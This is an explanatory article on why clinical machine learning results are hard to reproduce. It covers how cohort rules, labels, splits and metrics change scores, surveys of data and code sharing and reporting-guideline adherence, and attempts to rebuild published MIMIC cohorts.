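# Reproducibility in clinical machine learning when each team chooses its own patients, labels and scoring

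## What a clinical machine learning result depends on

Clinical machine learning trains models on patient records to predict medical outcomes, such as whether someone in intensive care will die before leaving hospital or develop sepsis (organ failure triggered by an infection) within the next few hours. Hospitals release few of these records to outsiders, so many teams use the same few databases. A paper's main result is usually a score for how well the model told apart patients who had the outcome from those who did not. In the plainest sense, the result is reproducible if another team can get the same score from the same records.

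A clinical machine learning result depends on the model, but also on which patients the team keeps, when in the stay it makes predictions, what it counts as the outcome, and how it scores the predictions. The database doesn't determine these choices, and most have several reasonable options. A team that tries to reproduce the result without knowing what the first team chose will probably end up with different data.

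### From hospital records to a score

A result can depend on which release of a database a team uses. A common starting point is MIMIC-IV, an archive of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its official page, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), describes the changes between releases. Version 2.0 added deaths from state records, which raised the number of intensive care patients with a known date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. A team counting deaths within 30 days on the previous release would miss patients who died after going home, and would get no error message. Version 2.2 held 73,181 intensive care stays, and version 3.0, from July 2024, held 94,458. Version 3.0 also accidentally changed the codes of some laboratory tests (version 3.1 restored them), so a script written for one release could miss a blood test on the next.

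The team then chooses its cohort, the set of patients or hospital stays to study. Some of the rules for choosing it seem minor. For example, a patient who leaves intensive care for an operation and comes back has two stays in MIMIC-IV, and Johnson and colleagues let researchers decide whether to join them.

Minimum lengths of stay have a much larger effect. Researchers who predict death from the first day or two of data usually drop short stays, but they use different cutoffs. For a prediction at hour 24, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) required a stay of 30 hours, to exclude patients who were about to die or go home. The minimum was 36 hours in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) and 48 in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026). The 48-hour rule left 31,142 of the 65,366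 first stays of adults in MIMIC-IV. Among the excluded stays, 1,994 ended with a death in intensive care before hour 48, and in another 926 the patient left the unit early and died later in the hospital. Of the remaining patients, 13.4% (about 4,170) died in hospital, so the rule removed roughly 41% of all in-hospital deaths. Patients still in intensive care after two days are a reasonable population to study, and the paper defines its target that way, but a reader who saw only "mortality prediction in MIMIC-IV" would not know that shorter stays were excluded.

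A minimum stay often follows from the index time, the moment at which the model makes its prediction. The model may use only information from before that moment, and a patient must still be admitted at hour 24 to get a prediction at hour 24. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) places the index time between an observation window, which supplies the model's inputs, and a prediction window, in which the outcome counts if it happens. A model might predict whether a patient will develop sepsis within 12 hours, in exactly 12 hours, in 8 to 12 hours, or at any time during the admission, and the same patient can be a yes for one of these and a no for another. Many sepsis studies set the index time a fixed number of hours before the onset of the disease. Patients who don't get sepsis have no onset, so researchers have to assign them one.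 The paper describes two studies that drew it at random and one that used the last entry in the patient's record.

A label is the outcome value attached to a sample, and a sample is one row that the model scores, such as one stay or one hour of a stay. "Died in hospital" and "developed sepsis at hour 20" are both labels. The current sepsis definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection together with a rise of at least two points in a score of organ failure. Researchers usually infer the suspected infection from a combination of antibiotics and microbiology cultures. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, had records from Berlin without any cultures, so they used at least three days of antibiotics instead. This was sensible and they documented it, but it means that two datasets labelled "Sepsis-3"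 follow different rules. A narrower rule can measurably worsen a model's predictions. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* compared ways of identifying heart attacks and similar events in Dutch primary care data on 89,491 patients, and a model that relied on diagnosis codes alone, without medication codes, systematically underestimated the risk. A task definition is the full rule that turns a database into a cohort with index times and labels.

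Results also depend on how a team handles missing values, which arise because nurses and laboratories don't measure everything every hour. Do and colleagues carried the last known value forward and, where there was none, used the average of the training patients. Other teams drop sparse records, which also changes which patients are included. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tried eleven filters on intensive care data. Some removed impossible values. MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, contains a heart rate of 9,999,999, and removing 507 impossible readings from about 1.16 million cut the standard deviation from 9,291 beats per minute to 24. Another filter dropped every patient with two consecutive hours in which no vital sign was recorded. Such gaps can mean a scan, an operation or a transfer, so the filter removes a particular kind of patient. Subedar and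 colleagues found that filters of this sort changed the results for mortality, but the direction of the effect is unclear because they call it harmful in one passage and, for the filter on sparse records, an improvement in another.

The team then divides its samples into a training set and a test set. This division, called the split, should let the team score the model on patients who were not in its training data. *Multi-Task Prediction of Clinical Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit* (2021) used 73,190 stays by 52,196 patients in Florida, so a random split by stay would have put many patients in both sets. The researchers instead split by the date of each patient's first encounter, training on the earliest 80% and testing on the most recent 20%. Other teams cannot reproduce this method exactly on MIMIC-IV, because its curators shifted each patient's dates by a separate random amount and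 give only a three-year range for the true period.

Leakage occurs when a model receives information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, and it inflates the score. One form is having the same patient in both the training and test data. Another is using data from after the index time, when the prediction is made. For example, hospitals finalise billing diagnoses after discharge, so a model should not have them for a prediction at hour 24 of a patient's stay.

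Last comes the metric. The usual one is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and it has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. Form every possible pair of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. The AUROC is the proportion of those pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the outcome:

AUROC = correctly ranked pairs ÷ (patients with the outcome × patients without it)

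An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score depends only on how the model ranks patients by predicted risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC. Other metrics change with prevalence, the share of samples that have the outcome. One is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The curve plots the share of flagged patients who have the outcome against the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags.

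Methods with nearly the same AUROC can also pick out different patients as high-risk. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) compared methods of filling in missing values. In 22 pairs of methods, the AUROC differed by at most 0.011, which was not statistically significant. But of the patients that either method in a pair ranked in the riskiest tenth, only 51.8% to 75.0% were in the riskiest tenth under both. Two lists of 100 patients with that much overlap would share 68 to 86 patients.

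### Two teams and one word

In this invented example, a database holds 1,000 intensive care stays, one per patient, and 100 of the patients die in hospital, all within 30 days of admission. Stays of under 24 hours account for 200 of the stays and 40 of these deaths. Another 30 patients die after discharge but within 30 days of admission, 24 of whom had stays of 24 hours or more.

Team A drops the short stays and predicts death in hospital. Team B keeps every stay and predicts death within 30 days. Both call it mortality prediction. The two decisions are independent, so four datasets are possible:

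| Stays kept | Deaths counted | Deaths / stays | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours or longer (Team A) | in hospital | 60 / 800 | 7.5% |
| All | in hospital | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| 24 hours or longer | within 30 days | 84 / 800 | 10.5% |
| All (Team B) | within 30 days | 130 / 1,000 | 13% |

A useless model that predicts survival for everyone would be right 92.5% of the time for Team A and 87% for Team B.

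Excluding short stays can change the AUROC even when the model, which gives each patient a risk at admission, stays the same. Suppose the 40 early deaths each outrank 95% of the survivors, because those patients arrived visibly dying, and the 60 later deaths each outrank 80%. With all stays included and death in hospital as the label, there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The model ranks 40 × 900 × 0.95 = 34,200 pairs correctly for the early deaths and 60 × 900 × 0.80 = 43,200 for the later ones, so the AUROC is 77,400 ÷ 90,000 = 0.86. Excluding short stays leaves only the later deaths, and the AUROC falls to 0.80 if the survivors' scores are distributed as before. In practice, many short-stay survivors are the healthiest patients and the easiest to rank, so excluding them would probably lower the AUROC further.

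The choice of label also changes the score. Suppose the model ranks the 30 people who die after discharge above only 60% of the survivors, because they were well enough to leave. With everything else held fixed, Team B's AUROC on all stays is (40 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.80 + 30 × 0.60) ÷ 130, which is also 0.80. The two teams would then publish the same score for different tasks and appear to agree.

The same change occurs in real studies. *ICare-DT* (2026), which describes a forecasting model for intensive care, scored a single death forecast against two labels in the same 6,951 stays. The AUROC was 0.687 for death in a hospitalisation whose intensive care stay ended within the next 48 hours (324 stays) and 0.726 for death at any time in the hospitalisation (972 stays). Prevalence does not always change as it does in the invented database, though. In the study with the 48-hour minimum, most of the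 excluded patients had gone home alive, so the rule raised the cohort's in-hospital mortality from about 11% to 13.4%.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called this room to choose "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the many decisions about collecting, excluding and analysing data that nobody fixes in advance. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, they found that reaction times were excluded as too fast to be genuine below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other cut-offs. None of these is necessarily wrong. In their simulations of data with no real effect, a researcher who could use four common kinds of flexibility found a "significant" result 61% of the time, against the nominal 5%. They did not think researchers exploit this flexibility out of malice, but because people who face an ambiguous choice and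 hope for a result tend to find the convenient option convincing.

Minimum stays of 30, 36 and 48 hours closely resemble those reaction-time cut-offs. Clinical machine learning has a further problem because its papers mostly compare one model's score with another's, and the freedom to make such choices makes scores incomparable even when every team has no stake in the result. The systematic review *Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients* (2026) found cohorts so varied that a better score could reflect a better model or just a narrower dataset.

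Some choices are harmless. The Dutch primary care study also varied how many years of earlier records each patient needed, and this had no relevant effect. But researchers can't tell which choices are harmless before trying them. One way to test them is multiverse analysis, which *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes as listing the decisions, finding the legitimate alternatives for each, discarding implausible combinations and running all the rest. The number of runs grows quickly. Seven decisions with three options each make 2,187 combinations. Another way is a cross-team exercise, in which several teams independently carry out the same task and someone compares their outputs.

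### Which kind of reproducibility the choices break

In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers under eight meanings of the word. The most useful distinction for clinical work is between reproduction, in which another team tries to get a published result from the same data, and replication, in which a team tries to get the finding again on new data (Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi, 2020, *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*).

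In *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*, a review of 511 papers, McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021) divide reproducibility into three tiers. Technical reproducibility means that another team can obtain the exact published numbers under identical conditions. Statistical reproducibility means that the claim holds under resampling, such as a new random split of the data, even if the numbers change slightly. Conceptual reproducibility, which they also call replicability, means that the finding holds under conditions that match only its high-level description, such as the same prediction at a different hospital.

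The technical tier of reproducibility is the first to fail when choices are undocumented. McDermott and colleagues include cohort description and preprocessing in this tier, along with the release of code and data. Even a study on public data is not reproducible unless the researchers specify which samples they used, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023). They can do this with a manifest, a file that lists each sample's identifier, label and split. Shared code helps too, but Beam and colleagues warn that software libraries set many parameters by default and that these defaults can change between versions, so even the original team may not know every choice it made.

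The problem also affects the other tiers. Testing the statistical tier requires resampling from the same cohort, but a second team that has guessed at the inclusion rules is sampling from a different one. At the conceptual tier, it is hard to tell what a disagreement means. McDermott and colleagues note that this tier depends on how broadly the researchers define their task. In the invented example, Team B's result is a fair test if Team A claims simply to predict mortality, but it has no bearing on the claim if Team A claims to predict death in hospital among patients who stay at least 24 hours.

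## What published papers report and share

Surveys of many papers can show how often researchers document these choices. Some count how many papers share data or code, and others score how fully papers describe their methods. Sharing is easier to count, but it reveals less about the choices themselves.

### Data and code

McDermott and colleagues reviewed 511 conference papers from 2017 to 2019, annotating each by hand. Some were about health, and the rest, from computer vision, natural language processing and general machine learning, served as a comparison. About 55% of the health papers used public data, compared with about 85% in general machine learning and more than 90% in the other two fields. About 21% of the health papers released their code, compared with 39% in computer vision and 48% in natural language processing. Only 23% used more than one dataset, compared with 80% in computer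 vision and 58% in natural language processing. Health papers did better on one measure, with 44% reporting the variance of their results, for example across several random splits, compared with at most 37% in any other field.

Patient privacy probably accounts for much of the gap in data sharing, since hospitals can't post records the way vision researchers post photographs. It accounts for less of the gap in code sharing, because a script that selects patients usually contains no patient information.

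Those papers are now at least seven years old. In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) covered 528 papers from three conferences on machine learning for health and 2,082 articles from PubMed, the main index of medical journals, all from 2018 to 2024. Their main finding is that 74% of the papers used private data or did not share code.

The researchers classified papers by searching for keywords and checking the website Papers With Code. A paper counted as sharing code if its main text mentioned GitHub, GitLab, Zenodo or Colab. It counted as using public data if it named one of a list of well-known datasets, such as MIMIC or UK Biobank, or if Papers With Code linked it to a dataset. Otherwise, its data counted as private.

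By this measure, about 60–70% of the conference papers used public data, compared with 25% of the PubMed articles. Code sharing rose over time at the conferences but stayed below 20% in PubMed. Papers on electronic health records, where cohort and label choices matter most, shared code less often than papers on images, biosignals or molecular biology. Since PubMed supplied four-fifths of the sample, the overall figure mostly describes journal articles. Those articles were not a random sample, because the PubMed query took only open-access articles and dropped any record containing words such as "survey", "perspective" or "education".

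### Testing the 74%

Wu and colleagues checked their keyword search by reading 30 of the papers. The accuracy rates they published imply these counts:

| | Papers that really did it | Papers the search flagged | Flagged correctly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used public data | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Shared code | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The search put public data use at 33% because it missed datasets that weren't on the list. The true share in these papers was 50%. For code, both rates were 23%, but only because the search missed two papers and wrongly flagged two others.

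The 74% includes every paper that lacked either a public dataset or shared code. Overlooking a public dataset can therefore only raise the figure. The effect is limited because papers without shared code are counted anyway, and few papers shared code.

The published figure for papers that lack public data, shared code or both looks slightly too low. Wu and colleagues also report that about 24% of papers had code available, so at least 76% must lack one or the other. The small mismatch may come from counting slightly different sets of papers. Half of papers used public data, so if public data and shared code were unrelated, only 12% would have both and the figure would be 88%. The two are probably related, since the conferences do more of each, so these numbers suggest a figure between 76% and 88%. That range depends on the keyword estimate for code, which is uncertain. Seven papers out of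 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 41%, and a link to GitHub may point to somebody else's software.

The "or" in the headline also covers two very different situations. A team that trains on private records but publishes its full code lets others apply the same rules at their own hospitals, though they can't reproduce its exact result. If a team uses MIMIC and publishes no code, others have the same records but can reproduce the exact result only if the paper's text describes every choice.

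### The citation advantage

Papers with both public data and code had on average 110% more citations than papers with neither. Wu and colleagues take this as a reason to share, and the abstract goes as far as saying that a reproducibility mandate enhances the impact of the work. The data show only a correlation, and there are several other ways to produce it. Conference papers share more, and they may also collect citations at a different rate. The two groups didn't even have the same citation counter. For PubMed articles the team used a tool built on PubMed's own citation data, and for conference papers it used Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar, which count a wider range of citing documents. Well-known groups may also be both more cited and better able to prepare code for release. Most papers in the sample have fewer than ten citations, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an individual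 academic might not notice any difference. (Two of the three also helped build PyHealth, one of the open-source toolkits that the paper recommends.)

### What papers say about their choices

There is less evidence about how teams choose patients, labels and scoring. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (Adibi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes discussions at the ML4H 2024 symposium, one of the three conferences in the keyword survey. One table discussed public datasets, including MIMIC-CXR, an archive of chest X-rays and radiology reports from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. Participants described "unbelievable heterogeneity" in how researchers split MIMIC-CXR and said there was no agreement on task definitions or metrics.

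Participants also disagreed about which part of the radiology report to take labels from. A radiologist describes what is visible under "findings" and gives the conclusion under "impression". A team that uses only the impression can miss an abnormality mentioned only in the findings, and so label the same X-ray differently from a team that uses the findings. For health records more generally, participants estimated that researchers might be defining or interpreting up to half of the variables wrongly. They also estimated that no single benchmark of long-term patient records had been used for comparison in more than nine studies.

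These are remarks by people who work with the data, not measurements. The remarks also aren't fully independent of the keyword survey, because its first author, John Wu, co-chaired the discussion.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, reviewed 86 studies of intensive care models that combine kinds of data, such as vital signs with clinical notes. Two studies reported following TRIPOD, the standard reporting guideline for prediction models, and one reported following TRIPOD+AI, the newer version for machine learning. Code was available for 34. Most studies described how they split their data, at least in outline. Of the 86, 58 divided the data at random, 18 used cross-validation, and five didn't say. Eighty studies used structured data such as laboratory results, which always have gaps in intensive care, but only 36 of them described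 a method for filling in missing values.

In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of 75 sepsis studies, the reviewers could extract an AUROC or its equivalent from 64. The studies inconsistently described how they handled missing data, the timing of the predictors and whether code was available. Many gave enough detail to interpret the score but not enough to rebuild the pipeline.

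Some papers don't report the index time, which leaves the task itself unclear. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, examined 169 studies and counted a study as predicting the future only if it had an index time, predictors measured at or before it, a kidney outcome after it, and an identifiable follow-up period. Only 46 studies had a component that met these criteria. Another 122 classified disease that was already present at the time of measurement. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease largely from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, so a model that uses a current creatinine value to output a current diagnosis is partly reconstructing its own label. A near-perfect AUROC on that task is weak evidence that the model can predict who will develop the disease later.

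### What the guidelines require

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 items for any study that develops or tests a clinical prediction model. Several of them cover the choices that decide the dataset:

- For the cohort, authors should give the data source, dates, setting and eligibility criteria, and show how many participants passed through each stage of the study.
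- For the label, they should define the outcome and its time horizon, including how and when someone assessed it.
- For the inputs, they should define each predictor and when it was measured, describe any preprocessing, and explain how they handled missing data.
- For the evaluation, they should say how they divided the data, name every performance measure, and point out differences between the development and test data in setting, eligibility, outcome or predictors.

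The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2024) does a similar job for imaging and is more specific about splits. Authors should state whether they separated the data by patient or by image, and should generally keep all of one patient's images in the same set. If they use open data, they should use the established split, and if they release data, they should release their split with it, which comes close to releasing a manifest. For labels, authors should describe the reference standard, the benchmark that the model's output is scored against, precisely enough for readers to reproduce it. Instead of "white matter lesion burden", for example, they should specify where the lesions are, how they measured them and on which type of scan. However, the 2024 version no longer requires authors to define the data elements that go into and come out of their model.

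Both checklists set out what a paper should describe. Under the TRIPOD+AI item on code, authors report whether the analysis code is available, so a paper can satisfy the item by stating that the code is unavailable.

### How well papers follow them

Average adherence to the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist varies widely between reviews. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored 22 machine learning studies and found an average of 28.4%. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*, which covers oesophageal cancer, reports a median of 64.8%. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, which covers 28 studies of cancer patients, reports a mean of 60%.

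The reviews also disagree on the outcome definition, the item that matters most here. All 28 of the cancer studies got credit for defining their outcome, but only eight of the 22 COVID-19 studies did. Perhaps the pandemic papers really were that much worse, since researchers wrote them in a hurry and all of them appeared before TRIPOD+AI existed. But the scoring was also strict. Partheniadis and colleagues gave credit for an item only if a paper met every applicable part of it, so a paper that named its outcome but not when it was assessed would get zero. One reviewer did most of the scoring, after agreeing with a second on more than 90% of a sample. Reviewers' choices about scoring can therefore affect how well reported a set of papers appears to be.

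The item-level results are more useful than the averages. Of the 22 COVID-19 studies, 14 fully reported their eligibility criteria, three fully reported their data preparation, two fully reported how they handled missing data, and one fully reported how it had used the data for development and testing. The review included only studies that had tested their model on outside data as well as their own, so these were not the weakest papers in the field.

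Imaging reviews show some of the same gaps with a different checklist. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, 34 studies met 71% of the CLAIM checklist on average, but only seven described how they handled missing data. None of the 91 studies in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* met its checklists in full. Most were clear about data partitions and performance measures but less consistent in reporting preprocessing. The largest of these reviews, *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, scored 325 studies, which earned an average of 19.8 out of 38 points for methods. Scores rose with publication year, so reporting seems to be improving, at least in imaging of these tumours.

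### What a link to code leaves open

A paper could do well on all of these measures and still be impossible to reproduce. McDermott and colleagues warn that released code may not run, may leave out critical details, or may produce different numbers from those in the paper. None of the surveys above involved running any code, and the keyword search could not distinguish links to a paper's own work from other links.

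For clinical data, the query that turns the database into a cohort is the part most likely to be missing. A repository can contain a complete, working training script that begins by loading a finished table of patients. In the invented database of 1,000 stays, another team could run such a script without error on all 1,000 and never learn that the original table had 800. Researchers are now developing a separate guideline for code repositories, and their *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (2026) notes that the code in a prediction study serves several distinct purposes and that sharing it in a standard way is still difficult. Complete code can also spread mistakes. Wu and colleagues point out that many studies reuse preprocessing code from earlier studies that may not have been audited.

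Three-quarters of papers may fall short on sharing data or code, but a survey also cannot measure how much the missing information affects results. An undocumented exclusion could shift an AUROC by 0.001 or by 0.1, and a reviewer scoring the text would mark the paper down equally in both cases. Measuring the shift requires going back to the database and trying to rebuild the same cohort.

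## Rebuilding the patient samples of published studies

In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tried to rebuild the patient samples from 28 papers on predicting death from MIMIC data. They wrote database queries to match the patient descriptions for 38 experiments in these papers, then compared the size of each cohort with the published size. In half of the experiments, their cohort was more than 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest gap was 11,767 patients. All three researchers had helped to create MIMIC-III, the version they searched, so unfamiliarity with the database is unlikely to explain the gaps.

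### How they rebuilt the cohorts

The researchers screened 328 studies that used MIMIC and found 27 that developed a model to predict death. They added nine from reference lists, then dropped six that used waveform data (continuous traces from bedside monitors) or reported no AUROC. They also dropped two whose exclusion rules were too complex to apply. One of these two included only patients with a form of respiratory failure that the researchers could have identified only by searching the text of chest X-ray reports. The 28 remaining papers were therefore probably easier to rebuild than those dropped.

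They began every cohort with the same four exclusions: patients under 15, stays with invalid records (such as no heart rate), organ donor accounts, and stays of under four hours. They then applied each paper's rules. Where a paper seemed to imply a rule without stating it, most often a minimum stay, they added it. They didn't contact the original teams, because they wanted to know what a reader could do with the publication alone. Only three of the 28 papers had public code.

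Together, the papers used eight versions of the outcome, from death in hospital to death within two years of discharge. Some models used data from the first 12 hours, and others used data from the entire stay.

### What the papers left out

By the sizes that Johnson and colleagues list, 17 of the 38 experiments crossed the 25% threshold, and one rebuilt cohort was 3.4 times the published size. The rebuilt cohort was larger in 27 experiments, smaller in four and the same size in seven. This suggests that the original teams often applied exclusions they didn't report, since random misreadings would probably have made the rebuilt cohorts smaller about as often as larger.

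The table shows seven of the experiments. Its last column compares the AUROC in the paper with the AUROC of a standard model that Johnson and colleagues trained on the rebuilt cohort.

| Cohort | Death counted | Size, published / rebuilt | Death rate, published / rebuilt | AUROC, published / rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with more than six clinical notes | in hospital | 10,202 / 21,969 | not given / 13.5% | 0.812 / 0.878 |
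| Acute kidney injury | in hospital | 1,400 / 4,741 | 30.7% / 23.9% | 0.875 / 0.881 |
| Alcohol withdrawal | in hospital | 3,054 / 1,985 | 12.8% / 13.8% | 0.934 / 0.957 |
| Sepsis, no missing data | in hospital | 2,002 / 2,251 | 21.1% / 39.6% | 0.822 / 0.790 |
| Cohort documented in a PhD thesis | within 30 days of leaving intensive care | 10,066 / 10,696 | 17.0% / 6.4% | 0.879 / 0.855 |
| Adults with one hospital admission | within a year of discharge | 31,244 / 29,572 | 12.1% / 24.6% | 0.853 / 0.912 |
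| PhysioNet 2012 challenge set | in hospital | 4,000 / 4,000 | 13.9% / 14.4% | 0.842 / 0.846 |

Many papers did not give the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counted as an adult, or whether a patient's return to intensive care counted as a new stay. Others gave rules too vague to apply. "Excluded patients missing data" could refer to any variable, whereas "at least one heart rate observation" can be written directly as a query. Several studies kept only patients in the medical intensive care unit, which can mean patients physically in that unit or patients under the care of its doctors. The two readings give different cohorts because some patients were in one unit while a different service treated them.

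Two of the papers studied adults with a minimum stay of about a day or slightly less, and they reported cohorts of 13,923 and 9,683 patients. Johnson and colleagues rebuilt these cohorts and got 17,545 and 18,396 patients, respectively. The difference shrank from 4,240 to 851, and the smaller cohort became the larger one. Much of the original difference therefore probably came from choices that neither paper reported.

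Other gaps concerned the label. Three papers on death after discharge reported far lower death rates than the rebuilt cohorts had. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the original teams had excluded patients who died in hospital and thought this too obvious to write down. Their figures support this for one paper. In the rebuilt cohort of adults with one admission, 24.6% had died by a year after discharge, including 12.5% who died in hospital. The difference, 12.1%, is the rate the paper reported. Hospital deaths do not fully explain the gap for another paper, which reported 3.3%. The rebuilt one-year rate was 29.8%, and removing the 12.2 points that were deaths in hospital still leaves 17.6%.

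A rebuilt cohort can also be the right size but contain the wrong patients. Johnson and colleagues call the cohort from the PhD thesis one of the most faithfully reproduced, which they credit to the thesis having room to describe the rules in full. But the published death rate was more than two and a half times the rebuilt one. The rebuilt sepsis cohort came within 13% of the published size but had almost twice the published death rate.

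The seven exact matches are weaker evidence than they look. Three come from a paper that drew a random subsample of fixed size, so matching it only required drawing the same number. The other four used the dataset from the PhysioNet 2012 challenge, a competition that gave every team the same ready-made set of stays. Two of those papers reported a death rate equivalent to 554 deaths in 4,000 stays, but Johnson and colleagues counted 574, so either the patients or the labels differed slightly.

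### Simple models on the rebuilt cohorts

Johnson and colleagues also trained two standard models on each rebuilt cohort: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a risk, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The inputs were simple summaries, such as the first, last, lowest and highest heart rate and the first and last result of each blood test. The researchers did not tune the models' settings.

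On the rebuilt patient samples, logistic regression matched or beat the published AUROC in 14 of the 22 experiments on death in hospital (64%), and gradient boosting did so in 18 (82%). Across all 38 experiments, the counts were 27 for logistic regression and 32 for gradient boosting.

Johnson and colleagues do not conclude that the published models were poor, because the difficulty of rebuilding the cohorts confounds the comparison. If an original team had excluded patients who were easy to rank, a rebuilt cohort that included them would be an easier test. The simple models also received blood tests from up to 24 hours before intensive care, which some of the original models may not have had. Many of the papers had another aim, such as summarising a patient's condition, and predicted death only to check the method.

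The four PhysioNet experiments offer the fairest comparison, because every team started from a common set of stays. Gradient boosting scored 0.846, against published scores of 0.818, 0.842, 0.846 and 0.860. It beat three of the four, but two of those by less than 0.004, and logistic regression beat only one. Johnson had co-written the papers with the two highest published scores. The simple models' large advantages came mostly from experiments in which the original team had chosen its own patients. In the paper with random subsamples, for example, the published AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.739 as the input grew from 24 to 48 to 72 hours of data, while the AUROC on the rebuilt cohorts rose from 0.906 to 0.931. More data should normally help, so the original team may have set up a different task from the one its paper described, but this can't be confirmed from the publication alone.

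### Trying every reading of a description

A team that finds an ambiguous instruction can try each plausible reading. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) did this in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* with a published method that had no public code. The method looks for artifacts, such as blur, folded tissue, air bubbles and pen marks, in scanned microscope slides. It learns from small image patches what clean tissue looks like and then flags regions it can't reconstruct well.

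The researchers found three ambiguous points in the published description, such as how much of a patch an artifact must cover before the patch counts as damaged. They trained five models to cover the possible readings, including one without the ambiguously described component.

Moutselos and Maglogiannis still could not rebuild the training data. The original paper reported 63,000 clean patches, but their 16 training slides yielded only 2,185, about one twenty-ninth as many. The paper did not specify the distance between neighbouring patches, the share of a patch that had to be tissue, or the magnification. They placed patches 512 pixels apart and required half of each to be tissue, and they note that a shorter distance alone would have multiplied the count several times. When a description has two or three possible readings, a team can train a model for each, but a missing number has too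 many possible values for that. The paper also gave three different counts of training slides, with 16 in one section, 24 in the results table and 14 in the discussion.

The rebuilt method had an F1 of 0.688, against 0.784 in the original paper. F1 combines the share of flagged pixels that are really artifacts with the share of artifact pixels that are flagged. To check their scoring, Moutselos and Maglogiannis also scored the released outputs of GrandQC, a rival tool. They got 0.755, against a published 0.762, which suggests that most of the gap for the rebuilt method did not come from the scoring. The biggest discrepancy was in pen marks. The original method reportedly found 86.6% of the marked area, but none of the rebuilt models found more than 60.6%. The shortage of patches is the largest known difference between the two studies, but Moutselos and Maglogiannis could not test whether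 it caused the gap and do not claim that it did.

The paper's main idea, a new component that trains the model to separate clean patches from damaged ones, still helped. Adding it raised F1 by 0.016 in one training run and 0.019 in another, compared with 0.034 in the original study.

Moutselos and Maglogiannis also had to devise their own rule for deciding which pixels are tissue, based on colour and brightness, because the description left out that step. Blur washes out colour and makes tissue look brighter, so the rule discarded 41.4% of the area that annotators had marked as out of focus but only 2.6% of the air bubbles. The model detected 89.2% of the out-of-focus area that remained, but 52.7% of the total out-of-focus area. This resembles a minimum length of stay that removes the sickest patients, because in both cases the exclusion depends on what the study measures.

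### Which side made the mistake

A rebuilt cohort can differ from the published one for several reasons, and the difference alone doesn't show which one applies. The original team may have left a rule out of the paper, or its code may not have matched the text. The rebuilders may have misread a clear sentence. The database may also have changed. Many of the papers in the MIMIC study used MIMIC-II, while Johnson and colleagues searched its successor, which contains the same patients but takes admission and discharge times from a different hospital system. The times usually differ by a few hours at most, but that can move a patient across a minimum-stay cutoff.

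When a paper leaves out a detail of its method, rebuilders can sometimes test a guess against the published figures. Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, rebuilt 150 studies of drugs and other treatments, none of which involved machine learning, from the same insurance and primary care databases that the original teams had used. One study of breast cancer patients used a "modified" score for other illnesses and reported that 97% of patients scored zero, but only 12% did in the rebuilt cohort. The standard score counts cancer as an illness, so the rebuilders guessed that the original team had removed that item. Removing it raised the figure to 74%, still well short of 97%. Wang and colleagues also contacted all 150 original teams. Of these, 81 replied, and 26 of those clarified the method or accepted the rebuilders'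 assumptions.

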